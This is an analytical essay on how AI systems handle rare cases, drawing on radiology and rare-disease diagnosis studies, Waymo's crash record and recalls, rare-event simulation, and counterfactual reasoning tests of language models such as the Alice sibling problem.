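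The radiologists averaged 0.58 across the 79 pathologies and CheXzero averaged 0.67. CheXpert did best on its own 12 pathologies, with 0.72, but those make up less than 60 percent of all positive findings. It can only guess on the other 67, and if we give it 0.5 for each, its overall average is (12 × 0.72 + 67 × 0.5) ÷ 79, or about 0.53.

Radiologists also did worse on rarer conditions. Agarwal and colleagues divided CheXpert's 12 pathologies into three groups by frequency. Both the radiologists and CheXpert scored lowest on the rarest group, though CheXpert's scores dropped more. CheXzero's scores depended less on frequency, and it beat the radiologists in all three groups.

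Learning from reports made the difference because developers no longer had to choose the pathologies in advance. CheXpert's developers had to decide which 12 to label. Radiologists writing reports mention whatever they see, including things they see once a year, so a large collection of reports contains much of the long tail that Langlotz had in mind. (Langlotz was one of CheXzero's developers.) Shared vocabulary probably also helped. A model that has learned what fractures look like and where the collarbone is should find it easier to recognize a broken collarbone, even if few reports mention one.

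### What the ranking leaves out

For 45 of the 79 pathologies, the panel did not put any of the 324 patients' chances of having the condition above 50 percent. The scores on those pathologies depend on how readers rank patients with low probabilities, such as whether they place a patient to whom the panel gives 3 percent above one to whom it gives 1 percent. A radiologist who gives both patients zero has made no clinical mistake, but gets only half credit for the pair. A program that produces finely graded scores will rarely give two patients the same score. Suppose a radiologist gives zero to both patients in 80 percent of pairs and orders 90 percent of the rest correctly. Her concordance is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, which happens to equal the radiologists' average. Ties may therefore explain some of CheXzero's lead.

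Agarwal and colleagues chose concordance because it doesn't depend on how common a disease is and works even without clear positive cases. They acknowledge that some of their conclusions change when readers are scored by how far their probability is from the panel's, but they consider that measure misleading for rare diseases. Treating the panel's judgment as the truth also penalises any reader who notices something the specialists missed.

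To act on a ranking, a hospital also has to choose the score above which a patient gets further tests, weighing missed disease against false alarms. For a rare disease, it has few positive cases from which to set that threshold. The study is good evidence that a model can learn to recognise rare findings without labelled examples of each one, but weaker evidence that it would make better decisions about those patients than a radiologist.

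### Fifty hard scans

General-purpose chatbots did far worse than radiologists on scans that experts had picked for their difficulty. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected 50 cases, about half of them CT scans and the rest MRI scans and X-rays. Each had a single correct diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five models each named one diagnosis per case, earning a full point for the right answer and half a point for a partly right one.

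The radiologists scored 83 percent and the trainees 45 percent. GPT-5 was the best model, at 30 percent, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.1 got almost nothing right. The gap was wide on every type of scan. On MRI, for example, the radiologists scored 98 percent and GPT-5 scored 45 percent. Setting GPT-5 to reason for longer made little difference, which suggests it had trouble recognizing what was in the image.

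These scores soon went out of date. In November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on the same 50 cases in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The model scored 51 percent through its web interface and averaged 57 percent over three runs through its API. The team keeps the cases private, so prior exposure to them in training is unlikely to explain the scores.

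The title's claim about trainees is less well supported. The original paper reports that trainees scored 45 percent overall but between 53 and 58 percent on each of the three types of scan, which can't both be right. Based on the scores for each type, the trainees' average would be about 56 percent, roughly level with Gemini 3 Pro's score.

The test also measures difficulty more than rarity. The two radiologists who selected the cases included only kinds that both had seen in the previous five years, which rules out most once-in-a-career diseases. The team's example of Gemini's progress is acute appendicitis, a common emergency. Gemini 3 Pro located the appendix and described its swelling, while GPT-5 had diagnosed a different bowel disorder. So the result doesn't contradict the chest X-ray study, which used ordinary hospital cases and a specialised program.

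### The cost of a confident mistake

In the first version of the exam, models had to give a diagnosis without stating any uncertainty. Version 2.0, released by the same laboratory in 2026, allows "I don't know" as an answer. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the new version has 200 cases, and readers rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4. A correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum score is 2,000, or 10 points per case.

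Suppose two readers each see ten cases and each get six right with full confidence. The first also gives confident wrong answers on the other four and scores 60 − 40 = 20. The second gives one confident wrong answer, says "I don't know" to the other three, and scores 60 − 10 = 50. Their accuracy is the same, but the second reader gives one wrong diagnosis instead of four. If *p* is the chance of being right, a fully confident answer scores 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points on average. This is better than the zero points for "I don't know" only when *p* is above one half, so a reader has to know roughly what *p* is to decide whether to answer.

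The radiologists scored 988.7 points, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the 16 models, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as accurate as the radiologists but scored fewer points than Fable 5. Much of the gap between the radiologists and the best models therefore seems to come from decisions about when to abstain. Open-weight models and models built for medicine answered almost every case and were often wrong with high confidence. The Decoder reports that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often.

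Radiologists also lost more than half of the available points, and professionals can be badly overconfident. Guetta (2026), in the ynet article *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* ("80% confidence, only 37% success"), describes an Israeli study in which professionals correctly diagnosed only about 37 percent of difficult X-rays while their confidence stayed near 80 percent. A well-calibrated reader who claims 80 percent confidence is right about 80 percent of the time. The professionals in that study and most of the models in the exam were far from well calibrated on hard cases.

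A model can also be right for reasons that won't help with an unusual patient. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, a 2026 study, sorted systems by whether they used the X-ray. Three radiologists were more accurate than every system on a balanced set of questions.

Researchers in Hyderabad found a similar weakness in the heatmaps that models produce to show where a disease is. The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* reports that they compared four models' heatmaps with the regions that radiologists had marked. *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a Russian account of the same work, reports that on typical cases the heatmaps were no more accurate than a template of where each disease usually appears. On atypical cases, where the template fails, two of the four models located the disease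 from the image itself. This is modest evidence that some models can use more than the patterns of typical cases.

Newer models still differ widely in how safely they handle uncertainty. The company Cortico scored 20 models on 900 cases in its own benchmark, *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 73.5 points, but its lead over the next four models, including GPT-6 Astra, was too small to be reliable. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came last with −116.6, a worse score than escalating every patient would have earned. Making models larger may not be enough to fix this. *Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology* (Yesil, 2026) summarises findings that larger clinical models are more accurate on average but more likely to make confident errors that contradict the evidence.

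### Diagnosing rare diseases

*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 rare diseases exist and that patients wait 6.2 years on average for a confirmed diagnosis. A model with a broad memory has an advantage in diagnosing these diseases.

The best-known favourable result comes from DeepRare, a system introduced in *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (Nature, 2026). A language model directs more than 40 specialised tools and knowledge sources, and the system returns a ranked list of diagnoses with its reasoning. Its developers tested DeepRare and five physicians with at least ten years' experience on 163 cases. DeepRare's first suggestion was right 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 54.6 percent for the physicians, according to The Next Web's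 *How an AI system beat experienced doctors at diagnosing rare diseases*.

DeepRare also beat 15 other programs, and its first suggestion was correct in an average of 57.2 percent of cases. *AI Tool Sets New Standard in Diagnosing Rare Diseases* points out that the comparison left out several newer language models. All the programs received symptoms as standard terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a shared vocabulary for describing patients, whereas a doctor in a clinic first has to work out which symptoms are relevant. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), a comment on the study, calls DeepRare a conceptual advance but says that its clinical impact remains unproven.

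Chen and colleagues built RaDaR, a language model with 32 billion parameters that specialises in rare diseases, and tested whether it helps ordinary doctors. They randomly assigned 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to use either the internet alone or the internet and RaDaR. Each physician diagnosed five cases in their own specialty, and 76 finished. Without any aid, both groups got 11 to 13 percent of cases right. Accuracy was 28.0 percent with the internet alone and 49.4 percent with the internet and RaDaR. Both groups spent just under four minutes per case.

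The doctors who used RaDaR were also more confident when they were wrong. They reported high confidence in 65.9 percent of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1 percent in the other group. The number of confident errors in each group also depends on how often its doctors were wrong.

| Per 100 cases | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses | 28 | 49 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 72 | 51 |
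| Wrong diagnoses held with high confidence | about 20 | about 33 |

RaDaR therefore prevented many errors but increased the number of confident ones, which doctors are less likely to check. The trial used written cases, so it didn't measure whether patients would have been better off. Its physicians had a median of only four years' experience, so it tested whether RaDaR helps non-specialists, not whether it matches experts in rare disease.

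### Why the studies conflict

Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) were much more pessimistic in *MIMIC-RD*, concluding that language models "severely underperform" at diagnosing rare diseases in real clinical settings. They started with 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. Software searched the patients' notes for rare diseases, and four medical students checked the results, leaving 145 patients. The researchers then asked five open models for the ten most likely rare diseases in each case. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, included about 40 percent of the diseases in its ten suggestions and ranked about 20 percent first.

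The models received only lists of symptom terms that software had extracted from the notes, with an average of 128 terms per patient. Many of those terms presumably had nothing to do with the rare disease, since hospital patients often have several problems at once. The lists also omitted the order of events, the results of treatment and much else that a doctor would use.

Other teams have measured how much this matters by giving a model the same patients in both formats. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for the team's own model, RareSeek-R1, on 4,306 hospital cases. Chen and colleagues made the same comparison with RaDaR at three hospitals.

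| Model and cases | What counts as correct | Full text | Symptom terms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RareSeek-R1, 4,306 cases | First suggestion | 68.4% | 19.2% |
| RaDaR, Peking Union | Any of five suggestions | 66.9% | 35.1% |
| RaDaR, Xuanwu | Any of five suggestions | 72.6% | 28.6% |
| RaDaR, Xijing | Any of five suggestions | 84.1% | 55.6% |

Changing the format therefore lowered scores by 28 to 49 percentage points, enough to account for a result like MIMIC-RD's. The format affects DeepRare too. On the Peking Union records, DeepRare scored about 35 points below RaDaR. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap partly to errors in turning the records into symptom terms. They were comparing a rival system with their own, but the drop in RaDaR's scores also suggests that format matters.

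Irrelevant terms also make diagnosis less accurate. Yang and colleagues also tested Exomiser, an older program that matches symptom terms to known diseases. For patients with more than four terms that matched the textbook description of their disease, Exomiser listed the right disease among its first five suggestions 13 percent of the time when given every extracted term, and 43 percent of the time when given only the matching terms. In curated test cases, a person who already knows the diagnosis has usually removed the irrelevant terms.

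Full text has a bias in the other direction, because it can include the results of tests that a doctor ordered after suspecting the right disease. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from RaDaR's, separates what a doctor knows at the first visit from what she learns later. GPT-5's first suggestion was right in 57.1 percent of cases at the first visit and in 81.0 percent once laboratory and imaging results were available. Much of the difficulty in diagnosing a rare disease is deciding to order those tests. Some of the RareLens cases came from published reports, which were written after the diagnosis was known and may have been in GPT-5's training data, so even 57.1 percent could overstate its accuracy in an ordinary clinic.

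Eiz AlDin and colleagues tested only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and no doctors. Their result shows only that those models did poorly with that input, so it can't show that models do worse than experts. The models tended to succeed with patients whose symptoms closely matched the documented profile of their disease, and to fail with those whose symptoms were ambiguous or unusual for it. This pattern is still a reason for concern, because we would expect it if the models mostly match patients to textbook descriptions, although doctors also find ambiguous or unusual cases harder.

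### Training on invented patients

Developers can partly make up for the shortage of rare cases by generating synthetic ones. Chen and colleagues trained RaDaR on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones, which language models wrote from databases of diseases and their symptoms. The published cases covered 3.5 percent of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and adding the synthetic ones raised this to about 33 percent. In a test with a smaller model, adding synthetic cases improved accuracy on these diseases by about 7 percentage points. A model trained only on synthetic cases did about as well overall as one trained only on the published cases.

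Performance kept improving slowly as the team increased the number of synthetic cases per disease from 1 to 30. It grew roughly as the number of cases to the power 0.082, so 30 times as many cases raised it by about a third (30^0.082 ≈ 1.32).

How a model is trained on its cases also matters. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) reports that ordinary training on diagnosed cases improved results on similar patients but often worsened them on a group of rare-disease patients from outside the training distribution. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised links between particular diseases and symptoms. They used reinforcement learning to train their own system to look up similar past cases before deciding, and it generalised better to the rare-disease patients. This supports Marcus's complaint as it applies to ordinary training, but suggests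 that a different method can reduce the problem.

Nearly 2,000 rare diseases are missing from RaDaR's training data because the databases don't describe their symptoms well enough to write a synthetic case. The smaller model also improved on diseases without synthetic cases, which Chen and colleagues interpret as possible transfer, but it remained less accurate on them than on the rest.

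## Self-driving cars in unusual situations

Driving is the usual example in arguments about the long tail, as with Marcus's overturned trailer. It is also the task in which AI systems have had the most real-world exposure. By June 2026, taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but they have also driven into flood water, past stopped school buses and into closed roadworks.

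### Why ordinary miles teach little about danger

Dangerous events are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, call this the curse of rarity and consider it the root of the long-tail problem in driving.

If an event happens on average once every ten million miles, the chance of encountering it at least once in *m* miles is 1 − e^(−*m*/10,000,000).

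| Miles driven | Expected number of events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| 271 million | 27 | almost 100% |

A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would need more than 800 years to cover ten million miles, so human drivers can't have learned to handle events this rare by practising them. Waymo's whole fleet has probably encountered each such event a few dozen times, which gives a neural network few examples to learn from.

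Proving that a car is safe takes even longer. Liu and Feng put the fatality rate for human drivers at about one per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate was lower.

Rarity also makes learning harder once the events are in the data. At each training step, the algorithm averages the weight changes that a sample of examples suggests. Suppose that a fraction *ρ* of the examples are safety-critical, and that the others contribute nothing on average. Each ordinary example still contributes random noise, which can drown out the few that matter. Liu and Feng prove, under a simplifying assumption about the noise, that

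*σ*₁² ≥ *σ*₂²/*ρ*,

where *σ*₁² is the variance of the contributions when all examples count, and *σ*₂² is the variance when only the critical ones do. If one example in a million is critical, the developers need at least a million times as much data to get an equally precise estimate.

One solution is to train only on the critical events, but someone has to identify them. According to Liu and Feng, the learner needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can compare actions that avoided a crash with actions that didn't.

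The proof assumes that ordinary driving does nothing, on average, to make a car safer in an emergency. This is close to a mathematical version of Marcus's premise that models do not transfer. The assumption is plausible for a system that has already learned everything it can from quiet roads, but less so for one that is still learning how lorries move and how long it takes to brake. Liu and Feng wrote in 2022 that self-driving cars were still significantly less safe than human drivers, but Waymo's crash rates have since made that statement out of date.

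### What the crash rates cover

Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with a benchmark for human drivers, which it builds from police records and mileage data for the areas it serves. Up to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95 percent fewer than the roughly 58 expected at the human rate.

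The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, did its own comparison. Its researchers started with 736 crashes on public roads in which automation was engaged, and estimated that only 22 percent were serious enough to be reported to the police (Carrier Management, 2026). Driverless Waymos had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (Smart Cities Dive). IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives the results by city.

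| City | Waymo's figures: injury crashes | IIHS: police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more (small sample) |
| All cities studied | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

IIHS also found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's overall figure. The difference in San Francisco is harder to interpret because the two columns cover different crashes in different years. Waymo also adjusts its benchmark for where in each city its cars drive, since dense areas have more crashes. It then raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this last adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction about 74 percent.

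Some of the remaining differences favour Waymo. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that its cars often drive empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. They also stayed off freeways during the IIHS study, and freeways account for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Waymo's own benchmark covers only surface streets and doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. On the other hand, IIHS counted human drivers' crashes only if someone reported them, but counted Waymo's if someone should have reported them, which probably makes the human drivers look safer than they are.

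These differences are probably too small to overturn the result. But the benchmark is the average for human drivers, including drunk and drowsy ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether Waymo matches an expert. Waymo says that no public data exist for a comparable study of taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

The averages also depend mostly on common kinds of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They were in 15, and this difference accounts for nearly half of all the injury crashes avoided. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of the 169 expected at the human rate. A system that always pays attention at ordinary intersections could achieve most of this improvement without being any good in unusual situations.

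Both comparisons leave out any strange behaviour that ends without a collision. Waymo also excludes crashes that its car may have helped to cause if nothing touched the car, because police data on human drivers exclude such crashes too. Most of the incidents that led to Waymo's recalls would not have changed its crash rate.

### Stopping too soon and driving on

In December 2025, a fire caused a large power cut in San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a second-hand news summary, reports that the stalled cars blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo suspended its service, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

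A human driver would have treated each junction as an all-way stop, which is the standard rule for a dark signal, and taken turns by watching what everyone else did. She would also have noticed the dark windows and realised that waiting for the light was pointless. A single dark signal is familiar, but this time so many failed at once that the hesitation of individual cars turned into a traffic jam. The immediate remedy was to have people help the cars and to take the cars off the streets.

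Four months later, a Waymo in San Antonio made the opposite mistake. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April. It detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but still drove in. Car makers in the United States must report safety defects to NHTSA, and the report counts as a recall even if the repair is a software update.

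The car's sensors had therefore given it the relevant warning, but it responded wrongly. A human driver would have drawn on basic physics, such as that water can be deeper than it looks and can carry a car away, and on the knowledge that turning round takes only a few minutes, although people misjudge floods too. Waymo recalled all 3,791 affected vehicles. As an interim remedy, it used weather limits and map changes to keep cars away from places where fast roads might flood, but this did not add to the cars' knowledge of water.

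Traffic Technology Today reports an earlier incident on 4 April, when another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water. The restrictions of 20 April were apparently not tight enough. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

A rule of stopping when in doubt would have prevented the flood incident but made the blackout worse. Liu and Feng describe the same trade-off in recognising hazards. A system that misses a dangerous situation may kill someone, while one that gives too many false alarms becomes too cautious to be useful.

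### School buses and conflicting rules

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymos stopped and then drove on while the arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) clearly explains why.

1. Waymo's designers had included features that keep its cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, among them school buses.
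2. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do.
3. With the new predictions, a car waiting behind or opposite a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus.
4. It then drove on in order to stop blocking it.

A human driver knows that a school bus's stop arm means children may be about to cross, and would not think the bus driver wanted her to get out of the way. Waymo changed its cars' priorities so that staying stopped for a school bus now ranks above not impeding it. The company recalled 3,067 vehicles and knew of 12 citations but no collisions.

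Waymo's designers had supplied the kind of general rule that Marcus thinks neural networks can't learn, and the car failed because it applied the rule in a situation that called for an exception. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) describes a similar problem with defining correct driving. If an out-of-control truck is approaching from behind, whether a car should run a red light to escape depends on who might get hurt. Designers can't list every such exception in advance, so adding rules turns part of the long tail of rare situations into exceptions to those rules.

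The fix also seems not to have been enough. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026 because most of the reported violations had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. Human error contributed to at least one of the later cases. Head Topics reports that in January 2026 a car stopped for a bus and then drove on because a remote worker had wrongly confirmed that no children were present.

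### Closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025, and construction zones there have caused it the most trouble. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction zone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes: the cars did not recognise the zone, or they gave too much weight to avoiding another freeway hazard.

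A human driver who sees a row of cones understands that somebody has closed the lane on purpose and that there may be workers behind it. She can infer this even if she has never seen that arrangement of cones before, and she doesn't take a gap between two cones as permission to drive through. Cones, signs and lanes are all common, so the scene is a new combination of known parts. On Marcus's account, networks can handle such combinations when every feature is familiar.

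This time Waymo withdrew from freeways, then updated its software so that the cars recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when uncertain. It also improved its information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and freeway service resumed on 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, followed by three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from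 the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway driving in the rest of the country.

It filed two further recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month it still had no final remedy for the closed-lane problem, so the cars stayed off freeways. None of these autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury.

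The other recall followed a crash and concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A less reliable account, AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, adds that the officer had waved the car to a stop on 8 May 2026, and that when cross-traffic hid him, the junction looked clear and the car rolled forward into another vehicle.

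A human driver remembers that the officer is still there and that the instruction still applies, which is too basic to need stating in a driving manual. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, making a lasting change to how the cars drive. The public accounts don't say whether the company trained the system on such cases or wrote a rule for them.

CBS News also lists traffic disruption at San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks among the software's difficulties, but gives no cause or remedy. A local driver would know when the show ends and which streets will fill with people, and could avoid them. This knowledge is easy to supply as a map restriction, but someone has to remember to add one for each event.

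### Inventing the rare events

Developers can also simulate dangerous situations instead of waiting for them on the road. One method, rare-event simulation, starts from a model of normal traffic and a continuous measure of safety, such as the shortest time to collision during a simulated drive. It then estimates how likely that measure is to fall below a danger threshold.

Running the model unaltered would waste nearly all of the computing time on safe drives. Developers usually use importance sampling, in which the simulation produces dangerous situations far more often than they really happen and corrects for this by weighting each one less. Suppose a near miss really occurs once in a million drives, but once in ten in the altered simulation. Each simulated occurrence then counts as 1/100,000 of an event (0.1 × 1/100,000 = 1/1,000,000). The developers get thousands of examples to test or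 train on, and still have an unbiased estimate of the true frequency.

A simulation won't produce odd driving unless its model of other drivers includes it. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, note that the available recordings often contain only typical behaviour. They built a model of drivers with bounded rationality, meaning drivers who try to choose well but have limited information and limited capacity to think it through. The model can estimate how often rare situations arise and generate ones that no one has recorded.

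Liu and Feng explain that the statistical error of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most such tests cover only short scenes with a few other road users. Real streets are much more complicated. A car that does well in simulation may also do badly on real streets if the simulated drivers behave unlike real ones.

A more basic limit is that a simulation can only produce events that its model allows. One that varies only the speed and position of other cars will produce many strange near misses, but never a flooded road. To include floods, designers have to think of them or build a generator broad enough to produce them. Similarly, testing one car at a dark junction would not have shown what happens when a whole fleet stalls across a city. Simulation weakens the curse of rarity considerably by making known kinds of rare events common, but it doesn't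 help with events that designers don't think of and their software doesn't generate.

After a car fails in an unusual situation, the company can generate thousands of variations of that situation. Since every car runs the same software, one fix can reach the entire fleet within weeks, whereas each human driver has to learn separately. The shared software also leads many cars to make the same mistake, as when seven entered construction lanes on the same day.

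### Safer driver or managed tail?

A supporter of scaling could say that the incidents are memorable but minor. Hundreds of people avoided injury because Waymo's cars replaced human drivers, and most of the recalls involved no collision. Human drivers also ignore cones and pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board considered how often they do the latter before it decided on the school bus recall. The cars are already better than the average driver when judged by injuries per mile on city streets, and both comparisons support this.

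A sceptic could answer that those figures come from roads and weather that people chose for the cars. When a new kind of difficulty appeared, Waymo often removed the cars from the places where it happened. If Waymo parks its cars during a storm while people keep driving, the benchmark includes the human drivers' storm crashes, but Waymo's record contains no storm miles. This effect was probably small up to June 2026, because the flood restrictions were recent, but it would matter more if such restrictions became more common.

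Remote workers also help the cars in rare situations, but they can misread the scene, as happened with the school bus. They can also help only so many cars at once, which is enough if unusual events are independent but not if a power cut affects a whole city.

The record supports the sceptic more on unusual situations than on overall safety. Waymo's school-bus violations and construction-zone incursions both continued after a fix, although the company had by then collected many examples of each. We would expect this if the software had learned the particular failures better than the purpose of cones and stop arms. But the fleet was also growing, so more incidents do not necessarily mean more incidents per mile. To interpret the record, we would need the rate of such failures before and after each fix, and the rate at which people make the same mistakes.

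Current reporting doesn't provide this information. According to the IIHS study quoted in Claims Journal (2026), the present system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously. IIHS wants national reporting of automated vehicles' crashes and mileage, but a crash database would not include a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything. Levesque's warning about averages applies here, because one such drive could kill several road workers, and 271 million miles may be too few to show how often that will happen.

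## Familiar problems with altered details

It's hard to tell how much worse Waymo's cars do in an unusual situation than in a matching ordinary one, because nobody can rerun a San Francisco street with one detail changed. Researchers can make this comparison with written problems. They take a problem that models solve, change its surface details or one condition while keeping its structure and difficulty, and check whether accuracy holds. A model that has learned how to solve the problem should do about equally well on both versions, while one that has mostly learned what the answers to such problems look like should do worse on the altered version.

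In ordinary base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. An altered version of the problem uses base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 is nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 is nine again, so we write 0 and carry 1, and the answer is 100. The procedure is the same in both bases, except that in base 9 we carry at nine instead of ten. But almost every sum on the internet is in base 10, so a model that relies on familiar sums will tend to answer 89.

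### Early tests

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, tested GPT-4 and other models on 11 familiar tasks and counterfactual versions of them. In one, a programming language counted list positions from 1 instead of 0. In another, the knights and bishops in chess swapped starting squares. The researchers also asked simple questions to check that the models understood the changes. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 and much worse in base 9. The models still solved some of the altered problems, so the researchers concluded that the models had some general ability but often relied on procedures tied to the usual conditions. People would also make more mistakes in base 9, so a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model is reciting.

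In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which each letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure was the same throughout, but GPT-4 succeeded 51 percent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of English words and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. The team later found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did much better but was still sensitive to how likely the answer was.

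*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A harder variant added an irrelevant detail. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but many models subtracted the five small kiwis. Such details lowered accuracy by 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview, an early version of o1, and by about 65 for the weakest model. Some of these errors are understandable, since school problems rarely include unnecessary numbers.

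### Alice's brother

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, avoided this ambiguity by changing only small numbers in a simple problem. Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. If she has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, the answer is 7, and if she has 4 brothers and 1 sister, it is 2. The researchers gave each model four such versions at least 30 times.

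Most of the ordinary language models tested were right less than 40 percent of the time. GPT-4o did best, with 59 percent. GPT-4 averaged 48 percent, but it was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. Asking it to think carefully did not remove the difference.

The researchers then kept the opening sentence but asked how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The second question has the same answer as the original, *M* + 1. Models that had failed the original mostly answered these questions correctly, whatever the numbers. They could therefore parse the sentence, add, and count Alice among the girls, but they did not reliably combine these steps when asked about her brother.

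This is better evidence of failed transfer than *GSM-Symbolic* provides, at least for strong models. Nezhurina and colleagues note that GPT-4o handled the changed numbers in *GSM-Symbolic* well.

Reasoning models did better. On a version about male and female friends, DeepSeek-R1 was right 59 percent of the time, though its accuracy still varied widely when the numbers changed. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70 percent on this and two harder problems, with little variation. But a smaller model, trained on R1's written reasoning, solved 94 percent of a standard set of competition problems and only 0.3 percent of the easier problems about friends.

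All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the researchers acknowledge that their problems are not very varied. The o1-preview and o3-mini results support the case for scaling, unless those models had already trained on similar problems.

### Has the model seen the test?

The Alice problem became public in May 2024. The next month, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved nearly every version of it. The model also succeeded when Bob replaced Alice, but its accuracy collapsed on a very similar, still unpublished problem with both characters.

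Nezhurina and colleagues suspected contamination, so they tested whether it could produce this pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly perfect on most versions of the original and rose sharply on the Bob version, but stayed low on the problem with both children. Contamination could therefore explain Claude's results, but this experiment doesn't show that it does.

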